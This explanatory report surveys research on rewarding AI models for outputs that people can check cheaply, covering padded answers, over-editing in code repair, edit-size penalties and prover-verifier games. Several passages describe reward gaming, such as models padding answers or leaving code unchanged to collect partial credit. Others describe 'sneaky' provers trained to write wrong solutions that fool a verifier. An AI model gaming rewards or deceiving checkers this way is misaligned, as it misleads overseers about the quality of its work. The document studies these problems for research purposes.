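Under the first reward, citing every fact scores far better than missing one needed fact, so a model that can't reliably identify the needed facts benefits from citing extra ones. Within 25 training steps, the average reward rose by 0.012, but the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33% and the average surplus grew from 0.5 to 2.0 facts. The program scored every answer correctly, so the padding came from the reward's weights.

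The corrected reward makes padding much less attractive. The loss from the first surplus fact comes mostly from missing the larger bonus for an exact answer, with only 0.05 from the charge. After that, most of the loss comes from the charge. Going from one surplus fact to seven lowers the corrected reward by another 0.37, including 0.30 from the charge. The same padding lowered the first reward by only 0.07.

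Under this formula, an answer that omits a needed fact can have a surplus of −1, which adds 0.05 to its reward. The bonus is too small to make the omission worthwhile in this example, but developers should still avoid it by setting negative surpluses to zero.

With the corrected reward, exact answers rose from 63% to 83% on 24 requests used to monitor training. On 64 held-out requests, they rose only from 53% to 56%, a difference of two requests that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The average surplus fell from 1.17 to 0.75 facts, but sufficient answers also fell from 78% to 73%, so some of the reduction may come from answers that left out needed facts. The model also stopped probing and used all 30 turns for sufficiency checks.

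A second run started from a separately trained copy of the model and used the same reward and settings. On the held-out requests, the share of exact answers fell to 6%, and answers had an average of 3.5 surplus facts. The reward fell too, so the model had lost the ability to do the task rather than found a loophole.

Simpler methods worked better. A one-sentence instruction to remove unnecessary facts raised Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of exact answers from 58% to 75% on 120 requests. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 examples of a procedure that tries removing each fact in turn. The trained model reached 92% on the held-out requests, but only 48% on three unfamiliar policies.

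A study with one small model can show that padding is possible even when scoring is perfect, because one clear case is enough, but it can't show how often larger models would pad or whether a surplus charge works in general. The two runs with the corrected reward ended 50 percentage points apart, and that reward changed several weights at once, so the study doesn't isolate the charge's effect. It also didn't time any readers, so it doesn't show how much checking time removing each fact would save.

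A charge per fact also favours the smallest sufficient set of facts over larger sets that also contain no unnecessary facts. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server that fails if its power supply fails or if both of its disks fail. Both explanations are minimal, but a charge per fact favours the power supply because it is one fact rather than two.

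Tsui and colleagues tested this on logic problems with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal sets. With a reward for success alone, a standard training method chose sets of 12 variables, none minimal. With a size penalty, every set it chose was minimal, but it found only 1.3 per problem. They then rewarded each set for what the group of attempts would lose without it, so a set that contained another successful set earned nothing. This found 12.1 minimal sets per problem. A rater checking a single claim may need only one sufficient set, but an engineer trying to prevent the next server failure needs to know about both the power supply and the disks.

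## Training models to make smaller code changes

Of the cases tested so far, code repair comes closest to charging a model for the effort needed to check its output. A reviewer should read every line that a proposed change touches, so the size of the change is an obvious proxy for that effort. In 2026, several research groups trained models with a reward that falls as the change grows. The models learned to make smaller changes, but none of the groups measured whether this saved reviewers any time.

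### Over-editing

Programmers review a change as a diff, a listing that marks removed lines with a minus and added lines with a plus. Suppose a two-line function should return the average of a list of prices but divides by the wrong number. The diff for the smallest fix is:

```
 def average(prices):
-    return sum(prices) / (len(prices) - 1)
+    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

The project's tests, which run the code and compare the results with the expected ones, fail before this change and pass after it. A longer change could pass the same tests while also converting text to numbers, skipping negative prices and returning 0 for an empty list. The reviewer would then have to decide whether each addition is right. For example, returning 0 hides the problem if other code needs an error when the list is empty. Researchers call it over-editing when a model changes more code than the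 fix requires.

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing on 400 short Python functions. They planted one or two small bugs in each, so they knew the smallest fix, which never touched more than two lines. For one function that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and code to handle missing values. Both versions passed the same five tests. Their measure is:

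excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(smallest fix, buggy version)

Here d is the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. In code, tokens are names, numbers, operators and punctuation marks.

Models that fixed most of the functions still differed widely in excess. Claude Opus 4.7 fixed 92% of them with an average excess of 0.07, while GPT-5.5 fixed 81% with an average excess of 0.30. Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut the average excess across 50 model settings from 0.195 to 0.131 and raised the share of working fixes from 81.5% to 83.7%, so developers can get part of the benefit without training.

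Training for correctness alone can make over-editing worse. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model only for passing tests. As training went on, the model fixed more programs, but its edit cost (changed lines divided by the length of the buggy program) rose above 0.6.

### Three rewards for smaller changes

Ke and colleagues then added an edit penalty to the reward for passing repairs:

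reward = 1 − β × σ(z) if the repair passes the tests, and 0 if it fails

z is the number of standard deviations by which the repair's edit cost exceeds the average for passing repairs in its group. The function σ, the same one as in the Bradley-Terry model, keeps the penalty between 0 and β. The penalty applies only when enough of the group's repairs pass. For the larger model on Python, the threshold was 80% and β was 0.05, so a passing repair never scored below 0.95. Even such a small penalty can have a large effect when every attempt passes, because of the way GRPO rescales scores within a group.

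Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, used a product instead, adapted from the length penalty of Li and colleagues:

reward = (0.2 × builds + 0.4 × old tests + 0.4 × new tests) / (1 + 0.33 × D / D_dev)

"Builds" is 1 if the code compiles and 0 otherwise. "Old tests" is the pass rate on tests that the code passed before the change, and "new tests" is the pass rate on those it failed. D is (changed characters + 1) × (changed lines + 1), and D_dev is the same quantity for the change a developer made.

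Because this reward gives partial credit, a model can score higher by doing nothing than by making a correct change. If the original code still builds, returning it unchanged earns almost 0.6, because the old tests still pass. A fully correct change earns 0.75 if it is the same size as the developer's, but only about 0.43 if it changes twice as many characters and lines. A reward computed as a product avoids this problem only if an output that does nothing is worth zero.

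The reward in the study by Zhu and colleagues was a subtraction:

reward = 0.1 − excess if the repair passes the tests, and −0.2 if it fails

A working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores below a broken one. For example, if a 100-token function has a one-token bug, a repair that fixes the bug and adds 50 tokens changes 51 tokens out of 150, so its excess is 0.34 − 0.01 = 0.33 and its reward is −0.23. This scoring may do little harm when every bug has a tiny fix, but it would be a serious flaw on tasks where the model can find only a long fix.

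| | Which outputs the penalty applies to | What edit size is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ke and colleagues | Passing repairs, if enough of the group pass | Other passing repairs of the same program |
| Zhong and colleagues | Every output | The developer's own change |
| Zhu and colleagues | Passing repairs | The known smallest fix |

*BoostAPR* (2026) describes a reward closer to V − λC. It subtracts a capped penalty for edit size from the score of every candidate repair, including those that fail tests. A charge for checking could reasonably exempt failed repairs if the tests reject them before a person reads them. Faulty repairs that pass the tests still reach a reviewer, but all of these rewards treat them as correct.

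### What the models learned

Ke and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The models made their own training data by planting bugs in correct programs, producing 10,242 faulty programs in Python and 11,200 in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. A repair counts toward the main score only if it passes every test and changes no more lines than the reference fix. The table gives results for the larger model.

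| | Python: passes tests | Python: passes with a small enough edit | Verilog: passes tests | Verilog: passes with a small enough edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Prompted to make minimal changes | 87.2% | 66.5% | 57.1% | 38.0% |
| Trained for correctness only | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Trained with the edit penalty | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

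The paper's main improvement of 31.4% is in percentage points, from 36.7% to 68.1% on Verilog. The smaller model gained more on Python, 34.2 points, but it passed the tests slightly less often than it did after training for correctness only (79.1% against 80.5%).

One example shows how a smaller edit can also be more accurate. A function was supposed to round halves away from zero but rounded them towards zero. The model trained with the penalty corrected the two faulty lines, while the model trained only for correctness rewrote the function and got negative halves wrong. However, the penalty has to stay small. Raising its weight, β, from 0.05 to 0.25 lowered the larger model's pass rate on Python from 91.2% to 88.8% and its rate of small enough edits from 81.6% to 77.9%.

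Zhu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with three other ways of teaching a model to make small edits. They trained Qwen3-4B on 4,141 programs with one to ten planted bugs, then tested it on the same kinds of bugs and on 20 new kinds. The last column gives the score on a general coding test, which was 32.6% before training.

| Training method | Fixed, familiar bugs | Fixed, new kinds of bugs | Excess, new kinds of bugs | General coding |
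|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the known smallest fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Copy the model's own smallest working fixes | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer its smallest working fix to its largest | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with the edit penalty | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that copied the smallest fixes learned to undo particular bugs. Its average excess on new kinds of bugs is low, but covers only the 45.8% of programs it fixed. Reinforcement learning preserved the repair rate and general coding ability. Without the edit penalty, it fixed 73.5% of programs with new kinds of bugs, with an excess of 0.189, so the penalty did not reduce correctness.

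That result partly reflects the data, because when researchers plant a small bug in a correct program, the smallest working edit is usually the right one. Zhu and colleagues found that a reward for small edits alone still produced working fixes 77.5% of the time, which they attribute largely to how they built the dataset. When they tested the trained model on real bugs in Java programs, the average edit shrank from 51.9 tokens to 35.3, while the share of bugs fixed fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. The smaller edits carried over to another language, but the model fixed too few bugs to show how the training would affect a capable one.

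Zhong and colleagues used changes developers had made to real Rust projects, including repairs, new features and renamings. They had found that four open models tended to edit other models' code more heavily than their own, so they trained Olmo 3 7B to edit 355 functions written by another model, Qwen3.5. On separate test functions by Qwen3.5, the average edit shrank from 413 characters to 233, and the share of edits that passed every test rose from 16.9% to 19.1%. Prompting Olmo with strict instructions to change only what was necessary did not reliably shrink its edits.

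Much of the reduction came from tasks that the model failed. On the Qwen3.5 functions that it edited successfully both before and after training, the average edit shrank only from 93 characters to 74. On functions by Olmo 3.1 32B, it grew from 94 to 96. Across the whole test, the trained model returned 19.9% of functions unchanged, which the partial credit for unchanged code may have encouraged. A developer who tracked only edit size would have counted every skipped task as an improvement. The model also often failed to apply a new name throughout the code when a task required it.

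### Which parts of a change are needed

All three studies trained models on single functions. Coding agents work on whole projects, where there may be many good solutions and no known smallest fix. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) therefore tested whether each part of a change was necessary. They took 7,660 successful patches (sets of changes) by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and split them into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They then undid one block at a time, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

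Most of the patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines on these tasks as the developer who solved the same task. But tests made up 61% of the extra edits, documentation 13%, and code only 21%. On average, 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of a developer's. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks, code made up 58% of the extra edits, and about a fifth of both agents' and developers' code blocks were unneeded.

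The comparison with developers depends on how strict the check is. Tests don't cover everything a program should do, so Goel and colleagues had a language model write further probes of the code's behaviour. They also counted a block as needed if undoing it made the program behave less like the developer's version. By this measure, 7.5% of agents' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were unneeded, compared with 3% of developers'. However, the stricter check favours developers because it uses their own patch as the reference.

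Goel and colleagues also traced each unneeded code block to the step in which the agent wrote it. Agents wrote 83% of these blocks while making the fix itself and 11% while revising it. Only 154 of the 3,987 blocks came from debugging, such as leftover print statements, so removing debugging code would eliminate few of them. This supports training models to write smaller fixes from the start, although the reduction may be modest if most of an agent's code is already necessary.

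Edit size is a poor guide to which code is unneeded. As a rough test, Goel and colleagues treated agent code as unneeded if it fell outside every function the developer had changed. They measured how often each method ranked such a block above one inside those functions, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking by block size scored 0.478, while undoing each block and rerunning the tests scored 0.718. The test is imperfect because the developer's choice of functions is not the only reasonable one, and nobody asked reviewers which blocks they would remove.

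A charge on every changed line would also discourage agents from adding tests. Tests take time to read, but they can make the rest of a patch easier to trust. In a trial with 1,962 artificial bugs, the tests that agents added caught 68%. Tests that the agents added or strengthened caught some bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed, and these made up 5% of all the bugs. A developer could charge for code and tests separately, or credit useful tests in V.

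Charging only for unneeded blocks could teach a model to leave out necessary behaviour that the tests don't cover. When Goel and colleagues removed every code block that neither the agent's tests nor the project's existing tests required, more than half of what they removed was needed by the stricter standard, and 11% of the patches stopped solving the task. The method can also miss over-editing within a block. If GPT-5.4's 60 added lines formed one block with the correction, undoing that block would bring back the bug, so all 60 lines would count as needed.

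### Whether smaller changes save review time

None of the three training studies timed reviewers, and neither did Goel and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues came closest to doing so. They asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of the developers preferred one repair, they chose the one with less excess change 94.8% of the time. This is good evidence that large rewrites to fix tiny bugs feel harder to review. But how hard a review feels can differ from how long it takes, as it did with the checklist in the study of agent traces.

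di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, did time reviewers. They asked 28 developers and students to review changes to a small Java game. Half of them received a new feature and a reorganisation of existing code in one pull request, and the others received the same changes as two pull requests. Splitting the work made no clear difference to review time or the number of faults found, but it did reduce false alarms. Both groups had the same amount of code to read, so the experiment does not test whether less code takes less time. It does suggest a loophole, because a model could split one large change into several small ones without saving reviewers any time. A size charge should therefore cover everything submitted for a task.

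Studies of past code reviews have had mixed results on whether smaller changes go through faster. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) summarises earlier research, including a GitHub study in which shorter pull requests were reviewed faster. In a study of the Linux kernel, size was linked to review time but not to how long the change took to enter the main code. Pansuriya and colleagues associate review effort with the amount and spread of the change, but argue that it also depends on people and working practices. Small changes also tend to come from simpler tasks, so we can't tell from these records how much time a reviewer would save on a smaller fix for the same bug. Meta's randomised trials timed reviews, but they varied whether reviewers saw AI patches, not patch size.

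A direct test would use the earlier timing protocol, including its planted errors, to compare two repairs of the same bug, one by the original model and one by the model trained to edit less. If reviewers checked the smaller repairs faster and caught at least as many faults, edit size would be a reasonable proxy for verification effort on that kind of task.

Such a test should include fixes that are short but hard to read. Suppose a shop gives members 15% off and other customers 10% off orders above 100. Both of these versions are correct:

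```
return total * (1 - 0.15 * member - 0.1 * (not member and total > 100))
```

```
if member:
    return total * 0.85
if total > 100:
    return total * 0.90
return total
```

If the charge counts lines, as the penalty of Ke and colleagues does, the one-line version is the smaller edit. But to check it, a reviewer has to know that Python treats "True" as 1 in arithmetic, and then work through each case. Counting tokens removes most of the one-line version's advantage, since both versions have about 20. Counting branches would favour it again, because the longer version has two "if" statements. When Zhu and colleagues added a measure of structural complexity to their reward, excess tripled to 0.151 and the repairs became more complex.

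Ke and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of their measure. Changing 1 line out of 3 gives the same edit cost as changing 10 out of 30, although the second change is probably more work to review. Dividing by program length makes programs comparable in training, but a charge for human effort should depend on how much a person has to read.

A size charge also discourages refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. If three files contain copies of the faulty average function, the smallest fix changes one line in each. A refactoring might change 15 lines to replace the copies with one shared function, but the next correction would then change only one line. Zhu and colleagues exclude refactoring from their study because its larger rewrites are intentional. Zhong and colleagues' reward allows for refactoring when the developer also made a large change, but it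 penalises a useful reorganisation that the developer did not attempt. Since C covers only the current review, developers who want such improvements have to include in V the effort saved on later changes.

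## Training against a weaker checker instead of charging a price

Every proxy for the verification effort C requires the developer to guess in advance what makes an output hard to check. The developer can instead leave C unmeasured and choose a checker of fixed, limited ability, usually a small AI model, then reward a larger model for correct answers that the checker accepts. If the checker misjudges long or convoluted solutions, the larger model gets more reward for writing clearer ones.

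In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained language models in this way and tested the results on people. They adapted the prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. The prover model writes solutions, and the verifier, a smaller model, scores them.

### Completeness and soundness

The game aims for two properties that come from the theory of interactive proofs:

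- **Completeness:** on every problem, the helpful prover gives a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover trained to deceive it.

A verifier is sound if it makes no false acceptances, even when someone is trying to cause them. Accepting everything would let every error through, but a verifier can also be sound and useless if it rejects everything.

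Neural networks don't meet either standard perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that was usually right and a verifier that rarely accepted wrong solutions from the attackers they trained. They proved that the two properties hold exactly when the game has reached a stable outcome. But the proof assumes that a prover can learn any rule for turning problems into solutions, and real training isn't guaranteed to reach such an outcome. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) reports further theoretical weaknesses in the 2021 version of the game.

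For some tasks, random checks provide soundness without any training. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks at least one of its 50 requirements, checking a requirement at random will expose a conflict at least 2% of the time, however the AI system defends the schedule. A hundred independent random checks would expose one at least 87% of the time. A trained verifier offers no such guarantee, because researchers can only test it against the attacks they think of.

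### One round of the game

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems with known answers and added 100,000 similar problems generated by ChatGPT. They trained the prover on one half and the verifier on the other. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main experiment the prover's initial training took about a thousand times as much computation as the verifier's.

Each round starts with training the verifier. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, and a program compares their final answers with the answer key. The verifier then learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using the same Bradley-Terry method as an ordinary reward model. Half of the solutions it trains on are correct.

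Next, the prover is told to play one of two roles. In the helpful role it should solve the problem correctly, and in the "sneaky" role it should write a wrong solution that looks right. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), shows a sneaky solution from the first round that is correct until the last step, where it gives five times nine as 36. A sneaky solution from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three and arrives at 75. Its arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

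The prover's reward depends on how far the verifier's score for a solution is above or below the average for that problem and role. For scores 0.6 above or below average, the rewards are:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 above average | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Incorrect | 0.6 above average | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| Correct or incorrect | 0.6 below average | −1 | −1 |

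In the helpful role, a correct solution that fails to convince the verifier therefore earns a lower reward than an incorrect one that is moderately convincing. The theory requires the opposite order, but Kirchner and colleagues found that training worked better when the reward put being convincing ahead of being correct. This choice could reduce accuracy on problems where the small verifier gives correct solutions low scores.

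Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put the role first, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit it. The helpful and sneaky solutions then differed so much in style that a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. They suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

After each round, the new solutions join the verifier's training data, and both models restart from their original weights. A trick that worked in one round is then less likely to work in the next. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones.

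### What human judges could check

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still correct.

The researchers then collected 15,983 judgments from 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. Each person saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. The researchers excluded four people whose results looked like guessing.

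People could reliably judge the model's solutions before it was trained for correctness alone. Afterward, they took longer and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI. The decline was steepest on problems that the model could not solve consistently. The test left out problems on which a model's solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round, so the effect may be smaller on problems that a model always solves.

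With the prover-verifier game, people's accuracy and speed improved from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as well as the original model's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. The reward did not measure human time, so the gain in speed was a by-product of writing for a small verifier. How much time this would save in ordinary use is uncertain, because of the 45-second limit and because the reported times cover only correct verdicts.

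The evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to detect comes only from an earlier pilot with a design flaw, which Kirchner and colleagues report in an appendix. Ten people judged solutions with a one-minute limit, but they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Practice should have made them better at detecting sneaky solutions, so it can't explain the decline in detection, but fatigue could. The paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning. The main results, that legibility fell under training for correctness and recovered in the game, come from the later test with 75 people.

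The pilot also included solutions from a version of the game without roles, in which the prover earned reward only for convincing the verifier. The verifier became harder to fool, but people did not become clearly better at judging the solutions. If that result is right, a more robust verifier doesn't by itself make solutions easier for people to check.

### How weak the checker should be

The game worked only when the verifier was much smaller than the prover, but not too small.

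| Verifier's initial training computation, relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, a weak prover and solutions that were hard to follow |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds |
| Equal | An accurate prover, but solutions that were hard to follow and a verifier that did not become more robust |

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work at all. If the verifier is as large as the prover, the sneaky prover may more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. But they didn't tune every setting for each size, so poor tuning may explain some of the failures. The human evidence for the equal-sized verifier also comes from the flawed pilot.

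Within the useful range, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, 8,000 training steps were not enough for any of the attacks to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation. Some attacks still fooled a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's computation until the fourth round.

The size of the verifier partly replaces λ, because it influences how much accuracy the prover gives up for clarity. Verifier size is harder to set, though. A developer with limited rater hours can interpret points per minute directly, but a ratio of training computation does not correspond to any particular person's ability or patience.

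### The legibility tax

In the game, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained for correctness alone. This loss of accuracy is the legibility tax, which Kirchner and colleagues relate to the alignment taxes described by their co-author Jan Leike. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Leike uses "performance tax" for the performance a system loses when developers align it, and warns that companies in a competitive market can't accept much of this loss.

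*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original legibility tax at about 20 percentage points, because accuracy was 60% with training in the game and 80% with training for correctness alone. OpenAI says the game kept half of the improvement from training for correctness. These figures imply that the model solved about 40% of the problems before this training.

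Kirchner and colleagues think their experiment may overstate the tax. The prover's working was also the proof it presented, so the prover could not use working that the verifier might misjudge. They proposed training one model to solve the problem and a second to turn the first's working into a clear proof. This would also avoid training the working itself to look good. They warn that such training could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

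Later models show a similar tension between accuracy and legibility. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) gave two much smaller models part of the reasoning from each of 12 open models and had them finish the problems. More accurate models tended to produce less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for helpfulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for helpfulness.

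Longer reasoning also tended to help the small models more, which is another reason not to use length as a proxy for the effort of checking. On mathematics problems, small models judged the correctness of reasoning more accurately when it came from a model that ranked high for helpfulness. On graduate-level science questions, this link disappeared once Roytburg and colleagues accounted for length. They suggest that checking those answers takes factual knowledge that the small models lack. They did not test whether people found the same reasoning easy to follow.

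*Beyond Correctness* (2026) uses the same idea to reward reasoning that another model can use. The method cuts a model's reasoning off at a random point between 30% and 90% of the way through, and adds a bonus if a second model can continue from there to the correct answer. But neither model plays a deceptive role, so the second model gets no practice at rejecting convincing errors.

### Solving first and rewriting afterwards

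Kim and Lee tested the two-model proposal. They trained a solver only for correctness, then left it unchanged and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier. In its faithful role, the translator has to keep the solver's final answer, even if it is wrong. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

Kim and Lee also changed Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness, which required the prover to be correct on every problem. The new definition requires only that the verifier accept the solution when its answer is correct, so a system can be easy to check without always being right.

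The solver and translator both started from Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and the verifier from a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

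The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so rewriting barely reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to preserve a numerical answer. It doesn't show that the legibility tax is gone, because the rewritten solutions must also be easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test that with people. They judged from samples that the solutions became shorter and better structured, and reported that the sneaky translator took longer to fool the verifier in the second round.

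One of their samples raises doubts about this. The problem says that people borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out that 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the answer as 168. The sneaky translator's solution has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. The faithful solution is shorter than before training, but it leaves out 42 + 126 = 168, the one step that would show a reader which answer is right.

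The reward may also encourage the translator to make the solver's mistakes look convincing. When the solver is wrong and the translator keeps its answer, a rewrite that the verifier scores below average gets a reward of −2. A rewrite that scores above average gets a penalty proportional to how far above average it is, but with four rewrites per problem that penalty is always smaller than 2. A rewrite that makes the error obvious therefore gets a lower reward than one that partly hides it. This could matter a great deal, since the solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems.

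The ordinary game's 22.3% is also a weak baseline. It is 34.7 points below the solver, compared with a gap of about 20 points in the original experiment. Kim and Lee used different models, a different training algorithm and different instructions, and they stopped the ordinary game after four rounds because the sneaky prover no longer caught up with the helpful one. They also offer another explanation, which is that the ordinary prover had to write its proof straight away, while the translator started from the solver's finished working. Letting the ordinary prover reason privately first might have recovered much of the lost accuracy without a second model.

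### Whether rewriting helps people

Later work with human judges suggests that a clearer presentation may not be enough. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked 19 students to judge AI answers to 40 competition mathematics problems, sometimes with the AI's explanation and sometimes without. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. Each student made eight judgments in each condition, so the difference is about four verdicts out of 152 and may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the explanations helped.

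Small AI judges, by contrast, were right 55.0% of the time without the explanation and 84.8% with it when they had to answer immediately. An explanation can thus help a weak AI checker a lot but add little for a person who can work out the answer. This is a problem for any method that uses a small model in place of a human rater, although these explanations did not come from a model trained in a prover-verifier game.

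Zhu, Truong and colleagues also tested rewriting explanations, using only AI judges. They scored explanations by how often a judge reached the right verdict. The score gave equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and equal weight to cases the judge had got right and wrong without the explanation. On grade-school mathematics, the original explanations scored between 0.74 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Rewriting them in a numbered, formal or simplified style lowered the score for every model, by 0.015 to 0.080, and the simplified style lowered it most.

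The score rose when the rewriting added information. In one method, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised the score by 0.027 to 0.083. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten explanation marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.026 to 0.086. A translator that only rearranges the solver's text lacks this information, so it may need access to sources, tests or alternative solutions.

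### Combining a weak checker with a charge

A prover-verifier game and a checking charge require different things from a developer.

| | Prover-verifier game | Checking charge |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for training | Problems with known answers | Timed human checks and an estimate of C for every output |
| Human work during training | None for judging outputs | Regular re-timing as the model changes |
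| What the reward favours | Correct answers that a small model accepts | Valuable answers that people can check with little effort |
| Main gap | Human checking time is not controlled | A poor estimate of C can reward hasty approval |

The human judgments in the main experiment by Kirchner and colleagues took at most about 200 hours, all for testing, which is far less human time than timing outputs throughout training would take. But the game needs an answer key because, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out, these games optimise the legibility of the reasoning rather than the truth of the conclusion. In the mathematics experiments, the key determined which answers were correct. The bus-lane question has no such key, so a developer would have to hope that clear writing learned on mathematics carries over to transport reports. Kirchner and colleagues trained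 on only one dataset and did not test this.

The rewriting step offers a way to use both methods. The developer would train a solver without any charge and then train a translator with this reward:

reward = −λC if the rewrite keeps the answer and a checker can verify it, and −2 otherwise

Suppose the solver has concluded, as in answer B, that bus journeys became shorter and car journeys slightly longer. At λ = 0.10, a rewrite that takes 2 minutes to check earns −0.20. One that places the three relevant quotations next to the claims might take 1.2 minutes and earn −0.12. A rewrite that mentions only the buses, as answer A does, would be quicker to check but would earn −2 because it changes the answer. An empty rewrite would fail for the same reason.

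This prevents the charge from influencing which answer the system gives. With a direct charge at λ = 0.30, answer A outscored answer B. Here the translator can't switch to A, and at λ = 0.10 a faithful rewrite would have to take more than 20 minutes to verify before its charge exceeded the penalty for changing the answer.

The exact value of λ, the points deducted per minute of checking, would also matter less. When every rewrite in a group keeps the answer and passes the check, their rewards differ only in C, and GRPO's rescaling cancels λ. The developer would only need to estimate which rewrites take longer to check and by what proportion.

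However, the charge itself would not then stop the translator from removing support, so the pass-or-fail check has to do that. For mathematics, a small verifier trained against a sneaky translator could do it, and a program can also confirm that the final number hasn't changed. For answer B, the developer would need a judge that compares every claim before and after rewriting, and that judge could miss a dropped qualification. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee tried this combination. A first test could use the same grade-school problems, record how long people take instead of limiting them to 45 seconds, and measure whether they catch as many of the solver's errors after rewriting as before.

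## When checking gets faster but not more accurate

As answer C showed at the start, a charge on observed checking time rewards hasty approval as well as clear support.

### How the charge promotes answer C

Answer C, the fluent summary with a link to a long report, looks worth 0.85 and wins approval in 0.25 minutes, while answer B is worth 0.90 and takes 2 minutes to check. With a charge on observed time, C's lead over B is:

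(0.85 − 0.25λ) − (0.90 − 2λ) = 1.75λ − 0.05

C scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 0.03 points per minute. At 0.10, C leads by 0.125 (0.825 to 0.70). At 0.30, it leads by 0.475 (0.775 to 0.30). A developer who raises λ because raters are short of time therefore makes answers like C more attractive.

The table shows what happens when the developer corrects C's apparent value, its observed time or both.

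| Figures used for answer C | λ = 0.10 | λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent value, observed time | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| Apparent value, time for a sound check | 0.25 | −0.95 |
| True value, observed time | 0.275 | 0.225 |
| True value, time for a sound check | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Answer B, for comparison | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Either correction puts C behind B at these prices. If only the value is corrected, C moves ahead again above λ = 0.34, where its fifteen seconds outweigh B's extra value. Correcting only the time keeps B ahead at every price.

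### Support that speeds up approval

Three experiments with people show the same pattern. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested coloured highlights, chosen by the AI model, that link facts in its reasoning to the same facts in the question. The researchers took 120 highlighted responses, half of them wrong, to arithmetic and reading questions and made a copy of each without highlights. Each of 63 students judged ten responses, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes for each.

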